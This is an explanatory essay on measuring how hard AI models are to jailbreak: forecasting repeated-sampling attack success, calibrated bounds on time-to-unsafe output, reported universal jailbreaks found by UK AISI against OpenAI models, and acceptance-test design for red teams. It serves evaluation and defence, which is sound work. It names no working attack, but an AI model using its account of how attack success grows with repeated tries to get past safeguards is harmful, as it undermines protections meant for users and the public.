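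The full test covered 12 combinations of three attacks, two judges and two models (GPT-4.1-mini and Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct). Forecasts from 100 tries missed the success rate at 1,000 tries by an average of 1.66 percentage points, compared with 12.04 points for a naive forecast. The 1.66 figure is the average of the 12 published errors, though the paper's introduction gives 1.25.

The naive method treats each request's observed success rate as its exact θ. It therefore predicts that a request with no successes in 100 tries will never break, and that one with a single success will almost certainly break within 1,000. Its forecast for 1,000 tries is nearly the same as the share of requests already broken after 100, so it is a weak baseline.

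The formula can also be reversed to estimate how many tries it takes to break a given share of requests. In three cases, Feng and colleagues used 200 tries per request to forecast how many tries it would take to break 95% of the requests. They predicted 466, 382 and 197 tries, and the actual numbers were 484, 320 and 223.

### Where the forecast could fail

The beta distribution fitted the data acceptably in nine of the 12 combinations, was borderline in one and failed in two. In the poor fits, too many requests broke almost every time or almost never. The largest error was in the borderline case, where the method forecast 82.5% and the actual figure was 88.6%. Nine of the 12 forecasts were too low and two were too high, so the method tends to make models look slightly safer than they are.

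The beta model also implies that every request breaks eventually. Feng and colleagues describe a version in which some requests are unbreakable, so the success rate levels off below 100%. But 100 tries are too few to distinguish an unbreakable request from one with a θ of 1 in 100,000.

Wrong flags also add up over a long run. If the judge wrongly flags one in 1,000 answers, an unbreakable request has a 63% chance of appearing to break within 1,000 tries. The accuracy test could not reveal this problem, because the same judge scored both the short run and the long one.

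α ranged from 0.15 to 1.44 across the 12 combinations, so a tester can't reuse an α measured on another model or attack. The assumption of a constant θ also excludes attacks that learn from earlier answers. And if the attack fails on every request, as FAR.AI's random search did against the strongest models, a tester can't tell from the data how fast the success rate would rise with more tries.

### A curve without a fixed exponent

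In *Escaping Alignment*, Biroli (2026) argues that repeated sampling doesn't follow a power law with a fixed exponent. Biroli's model, adapted from the physics of glass, gives each request a barrier *E*, and each try succeeds with probability e^(−E). The barriers approximately follow a bell curve across requests, which implies fewer extremely resistant requests than the beta distribution does. As a result, the exponent, which Feng and colleagues treat as a constant α, keeps rising with the number of tries. In Biroli's measurements, it rose from 0.1 at two tries to more than 2 between 100 and 1,000 tries, with no sign of levelling off.

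Biroli tested the forecasts on two of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models, with 3 and 7 billion parameters, using 400 harmful requests. The fit used 100 random variations of each request, and the forecast went up to 10,000. Biroli's estimates of the unbroken share were typically wrong by a factor of about 1.2 on both models, compared with 1.7 and 1.9 for the beta method. But Biroli sampled 300 answers to each of the 100 variations, so the fit used 30,000 answers per request to predict the result of 10,000.

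Like Feng and colleagues, Biroli keeps unbroken requests in the calculation as censored observations. Leaving them out can cause a large error. For Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a simpler method that required at least three breaks per request could use only 80 of 100 requests. Its estimate of the typical chance of success per try was about 13%, compared with 6% when all 100 were included.

The number of requests also limits how far the curve can be trusted. After enough tries, the unbroken share of a fixed set depends almost entirely on its hardest request. That request has a constant chance of breaking on each try, so the curve starts to fall exponentially. Biroli says this effect explains the exponential drop that other researchers have reported. Once the exponential fall begins, the curve reflects a single request and is no guide to a larger population.

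Most of the breaks in Biroli's main results were probably false alarms. People who checked answers from the smaller Qwen model found that only 14% of those flagged by the main judge were harmful, compared with 79% of those flagged by a stricter judge. With the main judge, each of the 400 requests broke at least 90 times in 10,000 tries, but with the stricter judge, five never broke. Biroli's forecasts remained accurate with the stricter judge.

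On the smaller model, the two forecasts were equally accurate up to about 300 tries. If the exponent does keep rising, the beta method will predict too many unbroken requests, which would help explain why most of its forecasts were too low. Unbreakable requests would instead make its forecasts too high. A tester who can run only 100 tries per request should report both forecasts, since such a short run may not show which is better.

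### A lower bound for each prompt

A defender may only need to know how many tries an attacker can make before a break becomes likely, and can set such a bound without modelling the whole curve. In the eight-attacker example, the earliest break came at 4 hours. If a ninth attacker comes from the same population, each of the nine is equally likely to be the fastest, so the ninth has a 1-in-9 chance of beating the other eight. The earliest break time is therefore a lower bound with 89% *coverage*, meaning that if the whole procedure were repeated many times, the ninth attacker would take longer than the fastest of the first eight 89% of the time. The four censored attempts don't change the bound, because all of them lasted more than 4 hours.

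*Calibrated Predictive Lower Bounds on Time-to-Unsafe-Sampling in LLMs* (Davidov, Feldman and colleagues, 2025) uses a related method to set a separate lower bound for each prompt. *Time-to-unsafe-sampling* is the number of answers a model generates for a prompt, up to and including the first unsafe one. The goal is for the true number to be at least as large as the bound for, say, 90% of future prompts.

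A predictor trained on one set of prompts estimates, for each new prompt, how many answers the model can give before its chance of having produced an unsafe one reaches 10%. These estimates may be wrong, so Davidov and colleagues calibrate them on a second set of prompts. If 15% of those prompts produce an unsafe answer before the estimated number, the estimates are too high. The method then uses a lower quantile, such as the 6% point, until that share is no more than 10%.

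Calibration also has a limited budget, so a prompt is censored if it has given only safe answers when its share runs out. Davidov and colleagues therefore randomly choose which prompts to test up to the required number of answers, and skip the rest. If a prompt had a 1-in-4 chance of being chosen, its result counts four times.

Suppose the tester has 1,000 prompts that each need 40 answers, but can generate only 10,000 answers, so the tester selects each prompt with probability 1/4. If 20 of the selected prompts produce an unsafe answer before the bound, they represent 80 of the 1,000 prompts, and the estimated miss rate is 8%.

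When prompts need different numbers of answers, Davidov and colleagues choose the probability of testing each prompt to minimise the average weight within the budget. Unless this probability reaches 1, it is proportional to one over the square root of the number of answers needed, so a prompt that needs 100 times as many answers is a tenth as likely to be tested. Spending the same expected effort on every prompt would make it a hundredth as likely, and the few results from such prompts would have very large weights.

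The test used 99,442 sentences from a public dataset. Meta's Llama 3.2 1B completed the second half of each sentence, and an automated classifier checked the result for toxicity. Without calibration, the bounds were too conservative. A simple lottery that did not account for differences between prompts gave unreliable bounds when the budget was small. The optimised lottery kept coverage close to 90% at every budget, and its bounds became higher, and so more useful, as the budget grew.

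This experiment measured toxic text completions rather than deliberate attacks. The calibration budget also excluded the answers used to train the predictor, which were 500 for each of about 49,700 prompts, or roughly 25 million of the experiment's 30 million answers.

### What the coverage does not promise

The 90% coverage is an average over all prompts. If a tenth of the prompts were about weapons, the bounds could be too high for all of them, and overall coverage would still be 90% if the bounds held for all the other prompts. Davidov and colleagues warn that users can't select the prompts with especially high bounds and expect 90% coverage within that group.

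The mathematical guarantee is also weaker than the 90% target, by a margin that depends on the number of calibration prompts and the largest weight. With about 20,000 calibration prompts and a largest weight of 10, the method guarantees only 72% coverage, and there is still a 5% chance that an unlucky calibration set makes the true coverage lower. Coverage in the experiments was much closer to 90%, so the margin is probably pessimistic.

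The method assumes that future prompts come from the same distribution as the calibration prompts. This is a serious limitation in security, because attackers look for prompts that work instead of choosing them at random. The method allows successive answers to the same prompt to depend on one another, so it could cover an attacker who revises a request after each refusal. But a bound calibrated against one such attacker is not guaranteed to hold against another who revises requests more skilfully.

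### Stopping hopeless runs early

Davidov and colleagues set the budget for each prompt before seeing any answers. Stopping every run that looked hopeless would make the stops informative about when those runs would have succeeded. Testers can still save effort by stopping most of these runs at random, as long as each run has a known, nonzero chance of continuing.

Suppose 100 runs look hopeless after ten tries, but five of them would break by the 50th. Stopping all 100 after the tenth try saves about 4,000 tries but misses all five breaks. If the testers instead give each run a 1-in-5 chance of continuing to the 50th try, they make about 800 more tries and count each break they find as five. The estimated number of breaks is correct on average, but there is a 33% chance that none of the five runs continues and the estimate is zero.

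Maor Lotan, Feldman and Romano (2026), in *How Efficient Is Your Agent?*, apply this kind of weighting to AI agents that receive a series of tasks. For each task, they set an upper limit on the number of steps the agent is likely to need and decide at random whether to follow the run up to that limit. The probability of following a run can depend on earlier results but never falls below a fixed minimum.

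They also use predictions to fill in for the runs they don't follow. In the example above, let ρ be the predicted chance that a run would break if it continued. A stopped run then counts as ρ. A run that continues counts as 5 − 4ρ if it breaks and −4ρ if it doesn't. For a run that would break, the average over the lottery is

4/5 × ρ + 1/5 × (5 − 4ρ) = 1

and for one that would not break, it is zero. The prediction therefore can't bias the estimate, even if it is wrong. An accurate prediction makes the estimate less noisy, while a poor one can make it noisier.

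Maor Lotan and colleagues tested their full method on software engineering, information retrieval and instruction following. The method's coverage was closer to the target than a calibrated baseline's, and its limits were tighter. FAR.AI could use the same idea in its first screen by continuing to test a random tenth of the patterns it would otherwise drop. This would measure how many universal jailbreaks the screen misses.

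### What a human red team can use

Human red teams can also use a lottery to allocate extra time. In the eight-attacker example, three people reached 40 hours without a break. If only one of them can continue for another 40 hours, the testers should choose that person at random and give the result a weight of three. Choosing the most promising attacker would probably lead them to overestimate how many of the three would succeed. But with only one person continuing, the estimate can only be zero or three successes.

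The forecasting methods are much harder to transfer to human red-teaming because they need many comparable tries on each request. A person remembers what failed, so their second attempt on the same system isn't comparable to their first. Results from eight people who each make one attempt can't show how quickly the unbroken share would fall after the test ends.

Extrapolations to 400 hours vary widely. In the example, the Kaplan-Meier estimate is that 46.9% of attackers have no break by hour 40. If that share then followed a power law with the smallest α that Feng and colleagues found, it would be 33% at 400 hours. It would be 1.7% with their largest α, and 0.05% with a constant hazard of one break per 53 hours.

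## How many attempts a comparison or an acceptance test needs

A developer may want to know whether a new safeguard has made a system harder to break, and a buyer whether the system is hard enough to break. Answering either question usually takes more attempts than a red team of eight can make. Testers can estimate the number before they start.

### Ten minutes and seven hours

The UK AI Security Institute's (AISI) *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, describes tests of two leading models released six months apart. A universal jailbreak for requests about biological misuse took 10 minutes of expert time on the earlier model and more than 7 hours on the later one. The government's announcement, *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, calls this "a roughly 40-fold improvement" between model generations. AISI doesn't name the models,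 so they may come from different companies.

The evidence seems to come from one search per model. AISI gives a single time for each test and describes it as the effort of "an expert red-teamer". Davies, who presented the same two times in a talk, said they were how long it took "us" and called time-to-attack a "pretty rough metric".

If there was one search on each model and the hazard was constant, we can calculate how much of the gap could be luck. Under this model, a break time divided by its true mean follows the same exponential distribution on every system. Dividing one such value by another gives a ratio *R* that depends only on luck:

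P(R > r) = 1 / (1 + r)

*R* follows the F distribution with 2 and 2 degrees of freedom. It is above 39 in 2.5% of cases and below 1/39 in another 2.5%. The observed ratio is the true ratio multiplied by *R*. Here the observed ratio is 7 hours to 10 minutes, or 42, so the 95% interval for the true ratio runs from 42/39 to 42 × 39, or about 1.1 to 1,600.

The later model was therefore probably stronger, but it could have been slightly stronger or a thousand times stronger. More searches would have narrowed the interval quickly. With *d* breaks on each model, *R* follows an F distribution with 2*d* and 2*d* degrees of freedom:

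| Breaks on each model | Divide and multiply the observed ratio by | 95% interval if the observed ratio is 42 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 39 | 1.1 to 1,600 |
| 2 | 9.6 | 4.4 to 400 |
| 4 | 4.4 | 9.5 to 190 |
| 10 | 2.5 | 17 to 100 |

A second search on each model would have raised the lower limit on the ratio from 1.1 to 4.4, if the estimated ratio had stayed the same. For the earlier model, the extra search might have taken another ten minutes.

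The interval also assumes a constant hazard. If break times follow a Weibull distribution with shape *k* on both models, the factor of 39 becomes 39^(1/k). The interval is then 6.7 to 260 for a rising hazard with *k* = 2, and 0.03 to 64,000 for a falling hazard with *k* = 0.5. In the falling case, the later model could have been much weaker.

### What else could explain the gap

The two times measure different kinds of work. On the earlier model, the expert found and applied a publicly known vulnerability, so the 10 minutes exclude the time someone else spent discovering it. On the later model, the expert had to develop a new attack, presumably because the public ones no longer worked. If so, their failure is better evidence of progress than the ratio of the two times, and testers could check it with little effort by running the same public attacks many times on both models.

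The interval also assumes that AISI would have published this pair of times whatever they were. By then AISI had studied more than 30 leading systems, though not all of them for jailbreaks. If it had made one search on each of ten equally strong systems, there would have been a 48% chance that the longest search took at least 42 times as long as the shortest, compared with 4.7% for two systems. AISI warns that progress can look rapid or very slow, depending on which systems and types of misuse people compare.

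A real improvement is plausible, however, because several companies had added layers of safeguards against biological misuse, such as separate programs that monitor conversations. AISI's testers also had another six months to improve, which should have shortened the later search. If they did improve, the gap understates the difference between the models for an attacker of fixed ability.

Davies gives two other comparisons. One model took about 5 hours to jailbreak for biological misuse and about 10 minutes for other harmful requests. Among recent models from different companies, some took about 30 minutes and others about 5 hours. If each time came from one search, the intervals for the ratios of these times would be 0.8 to 1,200 and 0.3 to 390, so neither comparison alone would rule out luck.

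### The 2026 results

In the system card for GPT-5.5, OpenAI reports that AISI found a universal jailbreak for malicious cyber requests after six hours of expert work. The jailbreak worked on every such request OpenAI supplied, including in long agentic tasks. OpenAI then changed the safeguards, but a configuration problem prevented AISI from checking the final version. The six-hour figure therefore applies to safeguards that OpenAI changed before release.

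AISI tested GPT-5.6 in several rounds, and OpenAI changed the safeguards after each set of findings. According to OpenAI's system card, AISI found universal jailbreaks for cyber requests in every round, often within hours. Before release, OpenAI worked to reproduce and block the jailbreaks AISI had reported, but AISI expected further testing to find similar ones.

One search took 7 hours in 2025 and another took 6 hours in 2026. With one search each, the true ratio could be anywhere from 0.03 to 45, which is too wide a range to show whether progress had stopped. The domain also changed from biology to cyber, and so did the attackers. In February 2026, AISI introduced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. Davies had already said in his talk that his team develops more sophisticated attacks whenever defenders make progress.

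Access also differed. For GPT-5.6, AISI's testers could read the exact wording of OpenAI's policy and the reasoning of the program that monitors answers, and could immediately see how the classifiers had labelled each message. Ordinary attackers have none of this access and would probably need longer.

### How many breaks a comparison needs

A developer who plans a comparison should first decide what difference would matter. The *power* of a test is the chance that it detects a difference of that size. For the log-rank test, which Topol used to compare language models, a standard approximation gives the total number of breaks needed:

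breaks = 4 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / (ln r)²

Here *r* is the ratio between the two hazards, and half of the attackers work on each system. The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5%, and the 0.84 gives 80% power. The formula works because the logarithm of the estimated ratio has a standard error of about 2/√d after *d* breaks in total. A real difference must be about 2.8 standard errors for the test to detect it 80% of the time.

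The last column of the table assumes that the weaker system has a mean of 53 hours, as estimated in the eight-attacker example, and that each attacker works for up to 40 hours:

| True ratio | Breaks needed in total | Attackers needed on each system |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 191 | 207 |
| 2 | 66 | 79 |
| 3 | 27 | 36 |
| 5 | 13 | 20 |
| 10 | 6 | 10 |

Most improvements that would please a developer are too small for a human red team to detect. Confirming that a safeguard doubles the time-to-break takes about 158 attackers. With eight attackers on each system, the difference would have to be about thirteenfold for the team to detect it.

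The approximation also slightly overstates the chance of detecting a difference when breaks are few. If the hazard is constant, the exact F distribution gives a 74% chance of detecting a tenfold difference with three breaks on each system, and 86% with four.

Suppose the original data in the eight-attacker example came from an old version of a system, with four breaks in 212 hours, and the no-break variant came from a new version, with none in 320 hours. If the two versions were equally strong, each break would have a probability of about 212/532, or 40%, of falling on the old version. The chance that all four would do so is 0.4^4, or about 2.5%. With 95% confidence, the new version takes at least 1.35 times as long to break. So even though half of the attackers broke the old version and none broke the new one, the data rule out only improvements smaller than about a third.

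Using the same attackers on both systems can help because differences in their skill largely cancel out. Anyone who breaks one system may reuse the method on the other, so the testers should choose at random which system each attacker tries first. If most attackers are faster on the second system they try, the testers can compare only the first attempts, though this discards half the data.

### The buyer's risk and the developer's risk

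In an *acceptance test*, the result decides whether the buyer takes the system. Suppose the buyer requires a mean time-to-break of at least 100 hours. The *buyer's risk* is the chance of accepting a system that falls just short of that requirement. The *producer's risk* is the chance of rejecting a good system, where "good" must also be defined, for example as a mean of 1,000 hours.

Under the constant-hazard model, the buyer fixes the number of breaks to allow and then chooses the exposure so that a system with a mean of 100 hours passes only 5% of the time. If no breaks are allowed, the rule of three gives 300 hours. If one is allowed, the exposure *E* must satisfy

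e^(−E/100) × (1 + E/100) = 0.05

which gives 474 hours. For two breaks it is 630. The table shows how often systems of different strengths would pass each test:

| Breaks allowed | Attacker-hours | Mean of 100 hours | 200 hours | 500 hours | 1,000 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 300 | 5% | 22% | 55% | 74% |
| 1 | 474 | 5% | 31% | 75% | 92% |
| 2 | 630 | 5% | 39% | 87% | 97% |

All three tests protect the buyer equally well, but they differ in how often they fail a strong system. A system ten times as strong as required fails the 300-hour test 26% of the time because one attacker gets lucky. Allowing one break reduces this to 8% but adds 174 hours to the test. A developer who is confident in the system should be willing to pay for the longer test.

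A system twice as strong as required usually fails all three. Developers therefore have to exceed the requirement by a wide margin to have a good chance of passing, which makes it costly for a buyer to ask for more than the mission needs.

The share of accepted systems that are too weak depends on which systems developers submit, and it can be higher or lower than the 5% buyer's risk. Suppose 80% of submitted systems have a mean of 90 hours and the other 20% have a mean of 1,000. The weak systems pass the 300-hour test 3.6% of the time and the strong ones 74%, so about 16% of the accepted systems fall short, though only slightly. If the weak systems had a mean of 50 hours instead, they would make up about 1% of those accepted.

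### Acceptance without a model

A buyer who doesn't trust the constant-hazard assumption can instead count how many attackers fail within the time limit. To show with 95% confidence that at least 90% of such attackers would fail, the buyer needs 29 attackers, all of whom fail, since 0.9^29 is just under 0.05. The test needs 46 attackers if one break is allowed and 61 if two are. At the same confidence, the eight attackers in the no-break variant show only that at least 69% would fail.

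Giving 29 attackers 40 hours each takes 1,160 attacker-hours, far more than the 300-hour test, but the two tests support different claims. Under the constant-hazard model, a mean of 100 hours still allows a third of attackers to succeed within 40 hours. For 90% of them to fail in that time, the mean must be 380 hours, which takes 1,137 attacker-hours to demonstrate. Dropping the model therefore adds only 23 attacker-hours, though it does require 29 people instead of, for example, ten people with 114 hours each.

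The 29 attackers also have to be independent. If they work in teams of four and the correlation between teammates' results is 0.5, the number needed rises to about 73 under the effective sample size formula. Few organisations could find that many, so a buyer may have to settle for a weaker claim. If 14 attackers all fail, the test can show that at least 80% of attackers would fail. If five all fail, it can show that at least half would.

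### What to fix before the test

All these calculations assume that nobody changes the rules after seeing results, so the test plan should define a break in terms a third party could apply to the records, such as success on 54 of 72 named requests. It should also specify who decides doubtful cases.

Each attacker's time limit matters as much as the total exposure. The limit should be at least as long as the time a real attacker is likely to have. If that is impossible, the buyer should restrict the claim to the time the attackers worked.

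The stopping rule is the easiest part to get wrong. Suppose a system must go 300 hours without a break to pass, but a break occurs. The developer proposes extending the test to 474 hours, with one break allowed, and after another break proposes 630 hours, with two allowed. Each test on its own has a buyer's risk of 5%, but a system with a mean time-to-break of 100 hours now has three chances to pass. Its overall chance of passing is 9.4%, almost double the risk the buyer agreed to.

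Repeating a failed test has the same effect. A system with a mean of 100 hours has a 23% chance of passing at least one of five independent 300-hour tests.

A *sequential test* lets testers look at the results continuously, because its limits allow for this from the start. Abraham Wald developed the method during the Second World War. The testers compare how likely the record so far would be on a good system and on a bad one. They accept once it is 19 times as likely on the good one, and reject once it is 19 times as likely on the bad one. This keeps both risks at about 5%. For means of 1,000 and 100 hours, the rule after *d* breaks is:

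accept when exposure reaches 327 + 256d hours

reject if the *d*-th break comes at an exposure of 256d − 327 hours or less

In the eight-attacker example, the second break came after 11 hours, when the attackers had spent 81 hours in total. This is below the rejection limit of 185 hours for two breaks, so the test would have ended in rejection at the second break and saved 131 attacker-hours. In the no-break variant, the attackers spent 320 hours in total, just short of the 327 needed for acceptance.

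AISI has released a tool called optstop that instead continues an evaluation where uncertainty is high and stops where the estimates are precise or stable enough. This suits a tester who wants an estimate more than a yes-or-no decision. For time-to-break under a constant hazard, precision depends on the number of breaks, so the simplest equivalent is to stop after a chosen number of breaks. The plan also needs a maximum exposure, since a strong system might never break that many times.

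### When the developer repairs the system during the test

Most red-teaming of AI models is meant to find and fix weaknesses, and the system changes during the work. OpenAI's account of GPT-5.6 shows why such work can't also serve as an acceptance test. OpenAI spent more than 700,000 GPU-hours on an automated search for universal jailbreaks and measured the best one on CyberGym, a set of cybersecurity tasks. The attack solved 83.0% of the tasks with no safeguards blocking it, 10.0% with the initial safeguards, and 0% after OpenAI strengthened them.

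The 0% is good evidence that the repair worked against this attack but weak evidence about the next one, because OpenAI had designed the repair with this attack in mind. The account gives the total effort but not the number of universal jailbreaks found, so readers can't calculate the effort per break.

Four private red-teaming organisations also tested GPT-5.6 for more than a month, and OpenAI reports that it dealt with all their findings before launch. AISI found jailbreaks in every round and expected more, which suggests that a new search would have succeeded again, even if the model had a perfect score on a test of known attacks.

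A buyer can keep the two kinds of work apart by having the developer freeze the system after repairs. The acceptance test then starts from zero exposure, with attackers who have not shared their methods with the developer. Hours spent on earlier versions don't count, and neither do breaks that the final version prevents. If the developer changes the frozen system after a break, the buyer should treat it as a new system and require the full exposure again.

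### Military testing rules

American military buyers have used acceptance plans of this kind for decades, mainly for equipment that wears out or fails by chance. MIL-HDBK-781A, a 1996 Defense Department handbook on reliability testing, gives standard plans that balance the buyer's risk against the producer's. In one plan, each risk is about 10%, and a good system runs twice as long between failures, on average, as an unacceptable one. The test lasts 18.8 times the unacceptable system's mean time between failures, and a system passes if it fails no more than 13 times.

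If the unacceptable mean is 100 hours, this plan requires 1,880 attacker-hours, mostly because it has to distinguish a mean of 100 hours from one of 200. If the buyer and developer can agree that a good system has a mean of 1,000 hours, about 390 attacker-hours with one break allowed will keep both risks within 10%. The handbook's arithmetic assumes a constant hazard, so it applies to red-teaming only to the extent that this assumption holds there.

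The 2018 version of the Pentagon's cybersecurity test procedures, from the office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, instead divides testing into two stages. Testers first look for vulnerabilities in cooperation with the people who run the system. A red team then imitates a realistic enemy, and the testers assess whether a unit that depends on the system can still carry out its mission. This result is more useful to a commander than the number of hours the break took, but it depends on the scenario and is harder to write into a contract.

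The Pentagon added a manual on operational testing of AI-enabled and autonomous systems in December 2024. In 2025 the defence research agency DARPA started SABER, a programme to build a red team for AI systems used on the battlefield. Such a team could supply the skilled attackers that an acceptance test needs. That year, however, the defence secretary ordered staff cuts of about half at the test office that issued the 2018 procedures.

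A mission-based test could include a time-to-break requirement of the form given in Sanders's talk, that 95% of attacks fail for 12 hours. Demonstrating this with 95% confidence and without a model would require 59 independent attackers to all fail for 12 hours, a total of 708 attacker-hours.

### Safes rated by the minute

Safe makers have long accepted ratings based on time-to-break. UL, an American testing company, gives a TL-15 rating to a safe that resists attack with common tools for 15 minutes. TL-30 requires 30 minutes against a wider range of tools, and TRTL-60 requires an hour against tools and cutting torches. Only time spent working on the safe counts, not pauses to rest or plan.

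These ratings can rest on fewer attempts than the numbers above would require, because a skilled crew takes about the same time to cut through a given thickness of steel on each attempt. Under a constant hazard, one safe that lasts 30 minutes supports a mean break time of at least 10 minutes. If break times instead follow a Weibull distribution with *k* = 5, their standard deviation is only about 23% of the mean, and the same attempt supports a mean of at least 22 minutes.

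An attack on an AI model is much less predictable, because most of the effort goes into finding an idea that works. UL's clock would therefore be misleading here, because it would leave out the planning, which might be nearly all of the seven hours in AISI's later test.

A time-to-break rating for an AI model could usefully specify the attack as well as the time, as safe ratings do. A buyer who reads TRTL-60 on a safe knows that the testers had torches.

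### Whether to set a threshold

OpenAI expects that some universal jailbreaks will exist for any model, and it wants attackers to need "considerable time and effort" to discover them. Without a number, nobody can say whether a model has met this aim. A time-to-break threshold would give developers a target and let buyers compare competing systems. Developers and buyers would also have to agree on what counts as a break before money depends on the answer.

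A buyer who chooses the most capable model still needs to test it. When AISI compared models' scores on a science benchmark with their resistance to attacks from a public competition, the scores explained only about 10% of the variation in resistance.

The main objection to a threshold is that it rewards developers for using weak attackers. A developer who has to reach 100 hours can either strengthen the system or find slower testers, which is cheaper. Suppose specialists would break a system in 60 hours on average. It would pass the 300-hour test only 0.7% of the time if specialists tested it, but 37% of the time if the testers were a fifth as fast, even though the test was meant to limit the buyer's risk to 5%.

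The choice of attackers can greatly affect a test's result, as it did for GPT-5.6. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* reports that FAR.AI's toolkit found no universal jailbreak on GPT-5.6 Sol in tests that covered five domains, including cybersecurity. AISI's experts found universal cyber jailbreaks in every round before release. The comparison isn't exact, because OpenAI had blocked the reported jailbreaks by the time of release and AISI had much better access. Still, a developer who could choose between these two tests would have a clear reason to prefer FAR.AI's.

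The buyer can remove much of this incentive by choosing the attackers and paying them a bonus for each break. The buyer can also test the attackers on a reference system whose strength against specialists is known. For example, suppose specialists take an average of 10 hours to break the reference system, and eight candidate attackers all break it in a total of 160 hours. The candidates average 20 hours, so they seem half as fast, and the buyer could require 600 attacker-hours instead of 300. But the 95% interval for their average is 11 to 46 hours, and a cautious buyer who used the upper end would require about 1,400 attacker-hours.

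Developers have an incentive to hire weak attackers even without a threshold. If a developer only has to report that "red-teaming found no critical issues", the buyer is less likely to notice that the attackers were weak. With a threshold, the developer at least has to disclose the exposure, the number of breaks and who the attackers were, and the buyer can ask for a second team to repeat the test.
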